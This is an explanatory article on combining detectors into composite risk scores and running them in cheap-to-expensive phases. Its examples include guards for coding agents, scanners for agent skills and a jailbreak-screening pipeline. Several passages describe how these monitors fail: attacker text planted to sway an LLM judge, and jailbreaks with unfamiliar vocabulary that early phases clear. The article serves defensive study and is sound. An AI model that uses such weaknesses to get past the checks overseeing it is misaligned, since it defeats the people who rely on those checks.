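# Combining many classifiers into one risk score, and running them in phases

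## What is a composite risk score, and what is a phased pipeline?

Operators of email servers, software registries and chatbots have to decide thousands of times a day whether to allow an attachment, a code package, a user's prompt or a command that an AI agent proposes to run. No single test for harm is both reliable and light on resources, so operators use several. A composite risk score is one number that a system computes from the outputs of several tests and compares with a threshold. A phased pipeline runs the tests one after another, usually starting with those that need the fewest resources, so that few inputs reach the ones that need the most.

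Each such test is a detector, a component that inspects an input and returns a score or a verdict. All the detectors that protect one system make up its stack. A score is a number, often between 0 and 1, that should rise with the danger of the input. The detector turns a score into a verdict by flagging any input that scores at or above a threshold.

A detector's miss rate is the share of real threats it fails to flag, and its recall is one minus the miss rate. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The scores of threats and harmless inputs nearly always overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless inputs. Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of threats among all inputs, because each rate describes only one of the two groups. However, the base rate often determines whether a detector's alarms are useful.

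### Kinds of detector, from cheap to expensive

Of the detectors in common use, the pattern check takes the least computation. It matches text against written rules, such as regular expressions (short formulas that each describe a family of strings), without executing anything. Nio has a typical pattern check. It is a guard for coding agents, which are programs in which a language model writes and runs commands on a user's computer. According to core0-io's *Pattern Analysis*, a page of Nio's documentation, the check takes under five milliseconds, and its rules cover commands that wipe a disk, commands that read stored keys, and downloads that go straight into a command interpreter. Attackers can hide such strings by encoding them, so the check also decodes base64, a common encoding, and scans the result. In 2000, Axelsson observed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion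 Detection* that this kind of detection, which relies on predetermined signatures, has trouble with intrusions nobody has seen before and needs frequent updates to its signature database.

A deeper static check also doesn't run the code, but it parses it to work out what the code could do, such as whether the contents of a password file can reach a function that sends data over the network. Renaming variables or reordering lines defeats many regular expressions but has little effect on this analysis. However, the deeper check takes longer, and it has little to analyze when the threat is a paragraph of plain English.

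A small trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of written rules. Keshava, Parmsivan and colleagues (2026) put one at the front of a malware pipeline in *AI-Powered Algorithms for the Prevention and Detection of Computer Malware Infections*. It applies a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, to quick measurements of a file, such as its size, byte patterns and entropy (how random the bytes look). For prompts and answers, the equivalent is usually a small language model that outputs a probability of harm.

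A probe is also a small classifier, but it reads another model's activations, the numbers a language model computes between prompt and answer. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe. For them, it may well cost less than a separate text classifier because the model computes the activations anyway, so the probe's place in the ranking by price is approximate. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had added classifiers on activations for GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse.

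The next classifier in order of compute is the LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts to read an input and return a verdict on it. A judge can take context into account. For example, a command that deletes a directory is ordinary in a clean-up script but alarming in the installer for a calculator app, and a regular expression returns the same match for both. However, a judge requires a full pass of a large model over every input, and the input may contain text that an attacker wrote to influence the verdict.

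Running a file and watching what it does usually takes the most resources. This is done in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a program can do little damage. Keshava and colleagues use one to record what a file does to other files, what it sends over the network and which operating system functions it calls. They pass this sequence to a neural network that estimates the probability that the file is malicious. The record covers only what happened during the run, so it won't include the actions of malware that waits a week before acting.

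### Merging scores and running phases are separate choices

A composite risk score and a phased pipeline are separate designs, though descriptions of security products often treat them as one. A composite score is a single result computed from several detectors' outputs. Phasing means deciding after each detector whether to run the next one.

A system can merge classifier results without running the classifiers in phases. To label their training files, Keshava and colleagues combined the results of five antivirus engines into one label per file. They got the results through VirusTotal, a service that passes a file to many such engines, and no engine was skipped because of another's result. A system can also run phases without merging their results. For example, a pattern check could pick out suspicious packages and an LLM judge could read only those, with the judge's verdict deciding the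 outcome for each package it reads.

Many real systems both combine classifiers into one score and run them in phases, and the two can conflict. Nio runs all its rule sets on every command and decides from the accumulated score instead of the first matching rule, but a single critical finding ends the process at once with a denial. In core0-io's example, a download piped into a command interpreter scores 0.92 and goes no further. The pipeline of Keshava and colleagues ends in a model that combines the static classifier's verdict, the sandbox model's probability and some context, such as the privileges of the user who launched the file, into a single risk score. But the first stage has already sorted out the files it found plainly benign or plainly malicious, to reduce the work of the later stages, so only the remaining files get a combined score.

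The choice between a composite score and a phased pipeline matters most for a threat that every detector scores as only mildly suspicious. Suppose three detectors each return 0.4 and each has a threshold of 0.5. Depending on the formula, the composite score may be high enough to block the input. In a pipeline whose first phase accepts everything below 0.5, the second and third detectors never run on it.

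A phase can clear an input (let it through for good), block it, or escalate it to the next phase. Some phases have only two of these options, and which two they have greatly affects what the whole pipeline catches.

The strictest simple rule is any-fires, which stops an input if at least one detector flags it. The most lenient is all-must-fire, which stops an input only if every phase in turn flags it. A threat therefore has to evade every detector under any-fires, but only one under all-must-fire. Any-fires also stops every harmless input that any detector wrongly flags, whereas all-must-fire lets a later phase correct an earlier phase's false alarm.

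A pipeline built to save money often follows the all-must-fire rule without anyone deliberately choosing it. If the pattern check clears every package it doesn't flag, and only the judge can block, then the pipeline blocks a package only when both flag it.

### An invented example: 100,000 packages

Suppose a software registry receives 100,000 packages, bundles of code that other people will install, and 1,000 of them are malicious. The base rate is 1%. The registry has three detectors:

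| Detector | Recall | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern check | 95% | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| Trained classifier | 90% | 10% | 2% | 20 |
| LLM judge | 95% | 5% | 1% | 500 |

These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and the costs are in arbitrary units.

Used alone, the pattern check flags 950 of the 1,000 malicious packages, or 95%. It also flags 10% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which is 9,900. Only 8.8% of the 10,850 flagged packages are malicious, and the rest are false alarms.

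This happens because the harmless group is so large that 10% of it far outnumbers 95% of the threats. Better recall hardly helps. Catching all 1,000 threats would raise the malicious share of the pattern check's alarms only to 9.2%, while halving its false-alarm rate to 5% would raise that share to 16.1%.

Axelsson calculated the same effect for intrusion detection, where the base rate is far lower. His example is a site with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each touching ten records. Two records in every 100,000 then belong to an intrusion. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% at the same false-alarm rate reduces that share only to about 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters more than recall here too. At one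 false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by that point. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of plant control rooms. His input figures are also assumptions, though he argued for each one.

Of the 89,150 unflagged packages, 50 are malicious, or about one in 1,800. That proportion is reassuring, but if the registry clears every unflagged package, those 50 will still reach users.

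A second detector is useful because the flagged packages include too many malicious ones to approve them all and too many harmless ones to delete them all. About 1 in 11 of the packages it checks would be malicious, instead of 1 in 100, so a larger share of its alarms would be correct, provided that its error rates are no worse on packages the pattern check has already flagged.

### Defence in depth

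The belief that several imperfect barriers add up to a good one is older than software. *Defense in Depth*, by Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches to stop enemy breakthroughs. The people responsible for safety at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language and spoke of "lines of defense". The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958, and by 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission was applying it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) distinguishes three properties that the layers need: redundancy (several pumps instead of one), independence (each pump has its own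 pipes and compartment), and diversity (some pumps run on electric motors and others on steam). Three pumps that share one pipe are redundant but not independent, because a burst pipe stops all three from delivering water.

The best-known model of layered defenses comes from the study of accidents. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, likened defensive layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm; harm comes when holes in many slices briefly line up. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, noted that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". That emphasis suits a hospital, where nobody is looking for the holes, better than a system under attack. Reason (2000) did not attribute even accidents to chance alone, writing that mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns.

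AI developers now appeal to the same idea. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as layered, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, defines defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and adds that several developers' safety frameworks refer to it. The report illustrates the idea with a Swiss cheese diagram and with infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together cut the risk substantially although none works every time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safeguards for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, calls only for layers that rest on partially independent observations and models, so that one corrupted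 component does not defeat them all.

In the invented registry, the share of malicious packages that all three detectors miss, called the joint miss rate, depends heavily on whether their misses are independent. The detectors individually miss 5%, 10% and 5% of malicious packages. If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or one malicious package in 4,000, and under the any-fires rule the registry would most likely stop all 1,000. If instead the same 50 packages evade every detector, at least those 50 get through, and adding more detectors with the same blind spot won't catch them. The promise of layered defence rests on the first case, in which each layer misses few threats, the misses are independent, and the stack therefore misses almost none.

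## How are many detector outputs turned into one score?

Suppose again that three detectors each give a package a score of 0.4. Taking the highest score gives 0.4, adding the scores gives 1.2, and a formula called noisy-OR gives 0.78. If each 0.4 is a probability and the detectors err independently, the correct combined probability could be 23% or 99.97%, depending on how common threats were in the data behind the scores. A designer therefore has to know what the scores mean and how much the detectors have in common before choosing a formula.

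### Maximum severity

The simplest rule keeps only the highest score:

r = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The composite risk score r is the highest of the detectors' scores, s₁ to sₙ. If a pattern check gives a package 0.2, a trained classifier 0.7 and an LLM judge 0.3, then r is 0.7. When detectors return only yes or no, taking the highest score is the same as the any-fires rule, which flags a package if any detector flags it.

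The maximum has one real advantage, which is that adding a second copy of a detector never changes the result. But agreement between detectors does not raise r, so three detectors at 0.6 produce the same r as one at 0.6 and two at zero. False alarms also accumulate across detectors. In the invented registry, any-fires would stop about 12,600 of the 99,000 harmless packages if the detectors' false alarms are independent, compared with 9,900 for the pattern check alone.

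### Why scores need calibration before anyone adds them

A detector is calibrated if its scores behave like probabilities, so that about 80% of the packages it scores at 0.8 are malicious. Raw scores often aren't calibrated. A pattern check may only count matches, and an LLM judge's stated confidence is text that the model generates. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested detection pipelines on a simulated company network and on public malware data. Canale fine-tuned small language models to review alerts, and they gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example had contained 0.9. Including such a confidence in a sum adds the same constant to every total.

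A 90 from one detector can mean something quite different from a 90 from another, even after every detector's scores are rescaled to the same range, such as 0 to 100. One of Canale's classifiers, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a file, caught 99.9% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on familiar software. On harmless Windows programs built with tools missing from its training data, it gave 18% of the files scores above 0.999. A formula that treats these scores as probabilities would count each of those files as almost certainly malicious.

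To calibrate a detector, a designer runs it on labelled inputs held out of training, groups them by score, and replaces each score with the share of threats in its group. The designer can also fit a smooth curve through those shares. Either way, the calibration holds only for the base rate in the labelled data, and it goes out of date.

Canale measured how fast that can happen. A classifier was trained on three months of Windows files, and its threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files. Over the next eleven months, the classifier still ranked files almost perfectly. Its AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one, never fell below 0.9986. But the false-alarm rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, about six times the target.

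### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

SpamAssassin, an open-source email filter that dates from 2001, made this design familiar. Each of its rules is worth a number of points, which can be negative for features typical of legitimate mail. The filter adds up the points of every rule that matches a message and, by default, marks the message as spam if the total is at least 5. A message that matches rules worth 2.1, 1.4 and 1.8 points scores 5.3, so it is marked as spam even though no single rule would have been enough.

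A more recent sum of this kind comes from Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Write*, who built a tool that sits between a coding agent and the files it edits. Before the agent saves a draft, the tool estimates how likely a content filter is to reject it. It searches for seven families of pattern, each with its own weight, such as 0.50 for a private encryption key, 0.35 for an API key (a password for a web service) and 0.15 for personal data. The formula is

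s = Σ w_f × min(1.5, 1 + 0.25(n_f − 1))

where w_f is the weight of family f and n_f is the number of different matches in it. One API key adds 0.35, two add about 0.44, and three or more add 0.525. The tool also adds fixed amounts for very large files and very long lines, then caps the total at 1. A score of 0.10 counts as low risk, 0.40 as medium and 0.70 as high.

The damping term is included because a second API key is weaker evidence than the first, but it applies only within a family. A single string in a login header can match both the API-key family, which includes generic bearer tokens, and the family for signed login tokens, which has a weight of 0.25. That string would then add 0.60 to the score.

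Weighted sums also tend to give longer inputs higher scores, even when the inputs are harmless, because more rules have a chance to match. Each new rule raises the scores of some harmless inputs, so a threshold that suited 100 rules may be too low for 200.

### SkillsMetric, a composite score taken apart

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that teach an AI agent a procedure. Five static checks, called stages, each produce a normalized score, and a weighted sum combines these into a total from 0 to 100.

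| Stage | What it looks for | Weight | Most points it can add | Counts towards the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | Dangerous keywords and code, relative to length | 0.15 | 15 | Yes |
| Statistical anomaly | Byte statistics typical of encoded or encrypted data | 0.20 | 20 | No |
| Dataflow | Sensitive data that the code reads, transforms and sends out | 0.30 | 30 | Yes |
| Import anomaly | Unusual combinations of software libraries | 0.15 | 15 | Yes |
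| Capability mismatch | Code that does more than the skill's description declares | 0.10 | 10 | Yes |

The weights add up to 0.90. The remaining 10 points are for a bonus, which is 5 points when two eligible stages fire on the same skill and 10 points when three or more do. SkillsMetric flags a skill at 25 points.

Under these weights, only the dataflow stage can flag a skill by itself. A complete chain, such as code that reads a password, encodes it and sends it over the network, adds the full 30 points. No other stage can add more than 20, and the bonus never applies to a single stage. A skill with many dangerous commands but no other warning sign scores at most 15, which SkillsMetric labels low risk.

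Any two stages at full strength add up to at least 30 points, which crosses the threshold. At half strength, pairs that include the dataflow stage still reach 25 points if half strength counts as firing, but no other pair scores above 20. Chen and colleagues also suggest blocking skills automatically at 45 points, which no single stage can reach.

Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand, based on the signals they saw in harmless and malicious skills. They gave dataflow the most weight because complete chains are rare in harmless code, and capability mismatch the least because developers describe harmless skills inconsistently. They preferred this to learned weights because they had only 266 malicious samples, all synthetic, and because a reviewer can see what each stage contributed. They chose the threshold by looking at 138,133 real skills, 95% of which scored below 16.77. At a threshold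 of 25 points, SkillsMetric flags 1.75% of them.

Chen and colleagues rejected a multiplicative score, such as the geometric mean, because many attacks trigger only one or two stages. The geometric mean of five scores is the fifth root of their product, so a single zero makes the result zero. A skill with a complete dataflow chain and one stage that isn't triggered would look safe. The argument is sound, but their example of attacks that delete a user's files doesn't support it, because those attacks trigger no stage and a sum would also be zero.

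Excluding the statistical stage from the bonus is an attempt to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Encoded data usually triggers both that stage and the pattern stage, so their agreement is weak confirmation. But the two stages still add their ordinary points, up to 35 together, for what may be one encoded string. The stages that count toward the bonus also overlap. Chen and colleagues' example of a dataflow chain is code that reads credentials, encodes them in base64 and sends them over the web. Their example of a suspicious set of imports is the libraries for web access, base64 and the operating system. The same few lines could trigger both stages and earn 5 extra points for agreement.

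### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR treats each signal as a separate possible reason why something is malicious. If the signals are independent, the input is harmless only if every one of them is a false lead. Each new signal with weight w therefore updates the risk r as follows, starting from r = 0:

r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The r on the right is the old value. A signal of 0.3 raises the risk from 0 to 0.3, and a second signal of 0.5 raises it to 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The order of the signals doesn't matter, and the result never exceeds 1, so it needs no cap.

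The risk also never goes down, because a clean verdict has a weight of 0 and leaves r unchanged. Ten weak signals of 0.2 each bring the risk to 0.89. That may be right for a package that trips ten unrelated checks, but it's far too high for a busy employee's account that sets off the same oversensitive rule ten times in a morning.

Canale's pipelines use rarity weighting and decay. Rarity weighting discounts a signal according to how often its rule fires. In the version Canale recommends, the weight is w = s/(1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is the number of times the rule fires per day. A signal with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.03 if the rule fires 300 times a day. Decay halves the risk of each entity (a person, device, service or similar) every six hours. An entity triggers an alert when its risk reaches 0.7 and either two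 different signals contributed or one signal weighs at least 0.5.

When Canale lengthened the decay half-life from 1 hour to 24 hours, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, because harmless signals accumulated faster than evidence of attacks. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a security layer for AI agents with a related design, in which each risk entry expires after a set time. The layer also has several thresholds instead of one. As accumulated risk rises, it first adds a warning to the agent's prompt, then blocks dangerous tools, and finally stops the agent from starting other agents.

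The noisy-OR update also lets Canale spread risk between entities. A signal about one entity adds 40% of its weight to that entity's neighbours, which are the entities that appear in the same events. For example, a login session and the job it touches are neighbours. Entities with more than 150 neighbours don't pass risk on, because a popular shared service would otherwise connect nearly everything.

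To measure what spreading risk adds, Canale removed it and kept the same attacks, signals and budget of ten false alarms a day. The simulated company had 200 employees and 35 kinds of log. On 121 attacks that left traces in two or more layers of the company's systems, recall was 0.81 with spreading and 0.62 without it. On 238 attacks confined to one layer, recall was 0.66 against 0.63. The smaller difference makes sense because these attacks leave little evidence in other layers to combine.

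The simulation favours this method, as Canale acknowledges, because every layer is logged and the records that link people to devices are complete. Attacks were much harder to find in real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, because the records come from a single source and attackers' logins look like the many legitimate logins by people using a machine for the first time. At a limit of 100 false alarms a day, rarity-weighted fusion found none of the 169 attack cases, with or without spreading. It produced one useful alert after Canale added a neural network's signal.

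### Adding log likelihood ratios

A designer who knows the detectors' error rates can derive weights from them. The likelihood ratio of a flag is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a threat than a harmless input, calculated as its recall divided by its false-alarm rate. For the registry's three detectors, the ratios are 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, 0.90/0.02 = 45 and 0.95/0.01 = 95.

Bayes' theorem says to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. With 1,000 malicious packages among 100,000, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Under conditional independence, meaning that among threats alone, or among harmless packages alone, one verdict says nothing about another, the designer can multiply by all three ratios in turn:

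| Flagged by | Odds of malice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No detector run yet | 1/99 = 0.010 | 1.0% |
| Pattern check | 0.010 × 9.5 = 0.096 | 8.8% |
| Pattern check and classifier | 0.096 × 45 = 4.3 | 81% |
| All three | 4.3 × 95 = 410 | 99.8% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds = log prior odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

This method is called naive Bayes because it assumes conditional independence. It is a weighted sum whose weights come from measured error rates.

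Naive Bayes also uses clean verdicts, which noisy-OR ignores. The likelihood ratio of a clean verdict is the detector's miss rate divided by the share of harmless inputs it doesn't flag. For the classifier, that is 0.10/0.98, or about 0.10. If the pattern check and the judge flag a package but the classifier doesn't, the probability that the package is harmful is 48%, compared with 99.8% when all three flag it.

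The two formulas give different scores even when every detector fires. On its own, a flag from the pattern check implies a probability of 8.8%, one from the classifier 31%, and one from the judge 49%. Noisy-OR combines these into 68%, compared with 99.8% from the other formula, because it treats the flags as separate possible causes rather than as evidence of the same fact.

The likelihood ratio also explains the strange range at the start of this section. If 1% of the inputs in the calibration data were threats, a score of 0.4 is strong evidence of a threat because it raises the odds 66-fold. Three such scores give a probability of 99.97%. If half were threats, 0.4 is below the starting probability of 0.5 and is weak evidence of harmlessness. Three such scores give 23% when applied to inputs of which half are threats.

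### Double counting

Now suppose the registry's trained classifier flags exactly the same packages as the pattern check, although its vendor quotes a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Its flag adds no information, so the probability after both flags stays at 8.8%. The formula still multiplies the odds by 45 and gives 81%.

Part of that error comes from the vendor's false figures. But even if the registry tested the product and found its true likelihood ratio, 9.5, the formula would double-count the evidence and give 48%.

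Milder overlap also makes the combined score too high. Suppose the classifier really has the quoted error rates, but all its false alarms fall on packages that the pattern check also wrongly flags. Then 1,980 harmless packages get both flags, instead of the 198 expected under independence. About 30% of the packages with both flags are malicious, but the formula again gives 81%. Testing each detector separately would not reveal the problem, because both sets of error rates are correct.

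More training data doesn't fix double counting either. In *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, Langley and Sage (1994) describe a simple concept with eight possible inputs. Naive Bayes learns it easily, but after they add one redundant feature, it always misclassifies one of the eight, however many cases it is trained on. Their remedy is to leave out some of the correlated features. Domingos and Pazzani (1997) report in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* that this improved accuracy on some data sets and made little or no difference on others.

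### When wrong probabilities are good enough

Naive Bayes still has a good record. Domingos and Pazzani compared it with three more sophisticated learning methods on 28 data sets, including medical diagnoses, credit decisions and chess endgames. Its average accuracy was 79.1%, against 76.2% to 77.6% for the others. They also checked whether it did well because the features happened to be independent, and found that it did not. Hand and Yu (2001), in *Idiot's Bayes*, reviewed data and theory on why a rule can be so effective when its assumption is typically false.

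This is because a verdict can be right even when the probability behind it is wrong. If the true probability is 70% and the formula gives 99%, the verdict at a cut-off of 50% is still right. Domingos and Pazzani (1996) had already distinguished classifying from estimating probabilities in *Beyond Independence*. In the later paper, they showed that naive Bayes can be optimal for learning conjunctions and disjunctions, even though both violate its assumption. All-must-fire is a conjunction and any-fires is a disjunction, so naive Bayes can learn either rule from data.

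This record is only partly reassuring for someone building a security system. The most common class made up more than 80% of the cases in only one of the 28 data sets, and none resembles a registry where 99% of packages are harmless. When threats are that rare, true probabilities are often low, and double counting can push them above the cut-off, as it did when 8.8% became 81%.

The results also concern verdicts, and good verdicts don't guarantee a good ranking. A formula that counts every detector's evidence twice gets the probabilities wrong but keeps the inputs in the same order, while counting only one detector twice can reverse the order. Suppose the registry runs the pattern check, a copy of it, and a separate classifier. Package X sets off the pattern check and its copy, while package Y sets off only the classifier. The actual probability of a threat is 1.0% for X and 2.5% for Y. Naive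 Bayes counts the pattern check twice and ranks X higher, giving 8.5% for X and 0.14% for Y.

Where the order of the scores survives, that is enough for a team that reads the ten most suspicious alerts each day, or for an operator who sets the threshold by the share of inputs it flags. The actual values matter when a fixed number triggers an action, such as blocking everything above 0.9, or when another formula treats the score as a probability. Canale checked the fused scores with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Rarity-weighted fusion scored 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time.

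### Learned combiners

A learned combiner finds the weights from labelled examples. Logistic regression, the usual choice, computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ))

where the training procedure chooses the constant b and the weights a₁ to aₙ. For yes-or-no verdicts, naive Bayes has the same form. The difference is that naive Bayes works out each weight from one detector alone, while logistic regression fits them all together. Two copies of a detector then share the weight that one would have had, which largely removes the double counting.

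The method needs labelled threats, and its probabilities reflect the base rate of the training set. If half the training packages are malicious, the method gives a package flagged only by the pattern check a 90% probability of being malicious. The correct figure in the registry is 8.8%. Subtracting log 99 from b corrects this, provided the designer knows the real base rate.

Canale compared several rules on the same signals. The noisy-OR rules differ in how strongly they discount rules that fire often.

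| Rule | Recall | False alarms a day | Recall within 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.61 | 399 | 0.02 |
| Noisy-OR, mild discount | 0.62 | 290 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Noisy-OR, strong discount | 0.62 | 30 | 0.49 |

Three of the rules find about the same share of attacks, but the number of false alarms they raise differs more than tenfold. The maximum misses most attacks, but within the budget it still does better than the sum and the mildly discounted noisy-OR.

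On separate simulated periods, a learned combiner reached a recall of 0.59 within the budget, compared with 0.45 for the strongly discounted noisy-OR and 0.37 for naive Bayes. It also reached 0.59 when Canale trained it on only some of the attack types. The learned combiner's lead may shrink on a real network because the same simulator generated the training and test data.

### When one finding should decide

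A weighted sum can give a low score even when one detector's finding is decisive. If ten detectors have equal weights that add up to 1, and one recognizes a known piece of malware while the other nine find nothing, the score is 0.1. Adding detectors makes this worse, because each one's weight gets smaller.

Systems usually handle this with an override rule, which blocks the input or raises an alert if a designated detector fires, whatever the total score. Nio, for example, issues an immediate denial after a critical finding. The scanner that Li describes returns a malicious verdict without consulting the LLM judge if the score from the written rules is high enough. Below that level, the scanner can combine the judge's output with the evidence from the rules.

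An override needs a very low false-alarm rate, but it doesn't need high recall. For 90% of its blocks to be correct in the registry, its likelihood ratio must be at least 891. A detector that catches only 10% of malicious packages qualifies if it flags no more than about 11 of the 99,000 harmless ones.

Canale compared keeping the malware classifier inside the fusion with letting its confident verdicts raise alerts directly. With 3,000 new harmless programs arriving each working day, rarity weighting in the fusion discounted the classifier's frequent signals, and recall on malicious programs was 0.75. Direct alerts lifted recall to 0.95 and increased false alarms only from 42 to 45 a day. When the harmless programs came from unfamiliar build tools, direct alerts raised recall from 0.49 to 0.98 but increased false alarms from 47 to 582 a day. Canale therefore recommends monitoring how often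 the classifier's threshold produces alerts, since a sudden rise can reveal that its scores no longer mean what they did.

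## What do cheap early phases save, and what do they miss?

A system that merges scores needs a score from every detector. In the invented registry, that means running the LLM judge on all 100,000 packages at 500 units each. A phased pipeline runs the judge only on packages that detectors using fewer units have already flagged. This avoids almost all of those judge runs, but some malicious packages never reach the judge.

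### The expected cost per package

The expected cost C of an input is the cost of phase 1, plus the share of inputs that phase 1 escalates times the cost of phase 2, and so on:

C = c₁ + e₁c₂ + e₁e₂c₃ + …

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of running phases 1, 2 and 3 on one input. Phase 1 escalates a fraction e₁ of all inputs, and phase 2 escalates a fraction e₂ of the inputs it receives.

Suppose the registry follows the all-must-fire rule. The pattern check clears every package it doesn't flag and escalates the rest, the trained classifier does the same, and the judge decides what remains. If the detectors err independently, the numbers are:

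| Phase | Packages it reads | Malicious ones among them | Cost per package read | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern check | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Trained classifier | 10,850 | 950 | 20 | 217,000 |
| LLM judge | 1,053 | 855 | 500 | 526,500 |

The total is 843,500 units, or 8.4 per package. Judging everything costs 500 per package, about 59 times as much.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, use the same sum, with running time in place of cost, for GuardChain, a pipeline that screens prompts for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are attempts to get a language model to ignore its safety rules. The sum has to use the share of inputs that reach a phase, not the share it settles. The registry's classifier settles 9,797 packages but processes 10,850, and each package that goes on to the judge has already added the cost of both earlier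 phases.

The classifier adds about 2 units per package but saves about 49 units of judging. Without it, the pattern check would escalate straight to the judge, and the pipeline would use 55 units per package instead of 8.4. Making the pattern check more efficient would hardly help, because it accounts for only 1 of the 8.4 units.

Phases save this much partly because most traffic is harmless. If half of the packages were malicious, the same three detectors would use 226 units per package, and the saving would shrink from 59-fold to about twofold.

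The other reason is that many false alarms are acceptable in a phase that only clears or escalates, because it blocks nothing. The pattern check wrongly flags 9,900 harmless packages, which would be intolerable if it could block them. Instead, it sends them to the classifier, which uses 20 units on each. The classifier sends 198 of them to the judge, and the judge blocks about two. The designer can therefore set the pattern check to flag anything even slightly suspicious.

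### The face detector behind the method

The best-known early pipeline of this kind detected faces in photographs. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, slid a small window over each photograph at many positions and sizes and tested whether the window contained a face. Their test photographs had 507 faces and about 75 million windows, so nearly every window contained no face. An earlier system had used a fast neural network to choose regions for a slower one. Viola and Jones extended this idea to 38 stages, and a window had to pass all of them to count as a face.

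Each stage adds up simple features that compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, such as whether the band across the eyes is darker than the cheeks below. A useful first stage needed only two such features, which took about 60 processor instructions. Viola and Jones lowered its threshold until it passed every face in a validation set, and it then also passed 40% of the non-faces. The full detector had 6,061 features, but it computed only ten per window on average, because the first two stages rejected most windows.

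In their longer 2004 account, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, Viola and Jones tested whether this speed reduces accuracy. They compared one classifier that used 200 features with a chain of ten classifiers that used 20 features each. Accuracy was about the same, and the chain was nearly ten times faster.

Viola and Jones also worked out what each stage has to achieve. Ten stages that each pass 99% of the faces reaching them pass about 90% of faces overall, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. If each stage also passes 30% of the non-faces reaching it, only about six non-faces in a million get through all ten. The false-alarm target is easy to meet, but the recall target is demanding, and standard training doesn't aim for it. Viola and Jones point out in a companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, that learning algorithms typically aim for low error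 rather than extremely high detection rates. In the registry, for example, a classifier that never flags anything has an error rate of only 1%.

Relying on a first stage is also less risky in face detection than in security. The detector usually recognizes each face in several overlapping windows, so it can miss the face in one window and still find it in another, whereas the registry inspects each package once. Unlike face detection, security also involves attackers who may design packages to get past the first stage.

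### Early clearing limits recall

The registry's pipeline stops 812 of the 1,000 malicious packages, so its recall is 81%. The judge alone would stop 950. Of the 188 packages that get through the pipeline, the pattern check clears 50, the classifier 95 and the judge only 43.

Improving the judge therefore helps very little. Even a perfect judge would raise recall only to 85.5%, because the 145 packages that the earlier phases cleared never reach it. The pipeline's recall cannot exceed the recall of any phase that can clear inputs, including the first.

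Viola and Jones plotted detections against false alarms for their face detector. Loosening the last stage raised both rates until that stage accepted everything. To find more faces, they then had to loosen the stage before it.

Lower thresholds in the early phases can recover much of the lost recall. Suppose the pattern check can reach 99% recall with a false-alarm rate of 30%, and the classifier can reach 99% with a rate of 20%. The pipeline's recall then rises to 93%, close to the judge's 95%. Compute rises fivefold, to 42 units per package, but is still a twelfth of what judging every package would use.

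That remedy works only if the missed threats score just below the old threshold. In GuardChain, many scored far below that threshold. The pipeline has a pattern check, a classifier based mainly on word and character frequencies, and a small neural network. Majhi and colleagues tested it on 3,196 attacks from five collections kept out of the classifier's training data. The network alone caught 97.5% of them, but the pipeline caught only 1,286, or 40%.

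The network misses only about 80 of the attacks when it reads them all, so an earlier phase must have cleared at least 1,830 of the 1,910 attacks that the pipeline misses. Majhi and colleagues attribute these misses to unfamiliar vocabulary, to which the classifier assigns almost no weight. It therefore gives such a prompt a confidently low score instead of an uncertain one that would lead to escalation.

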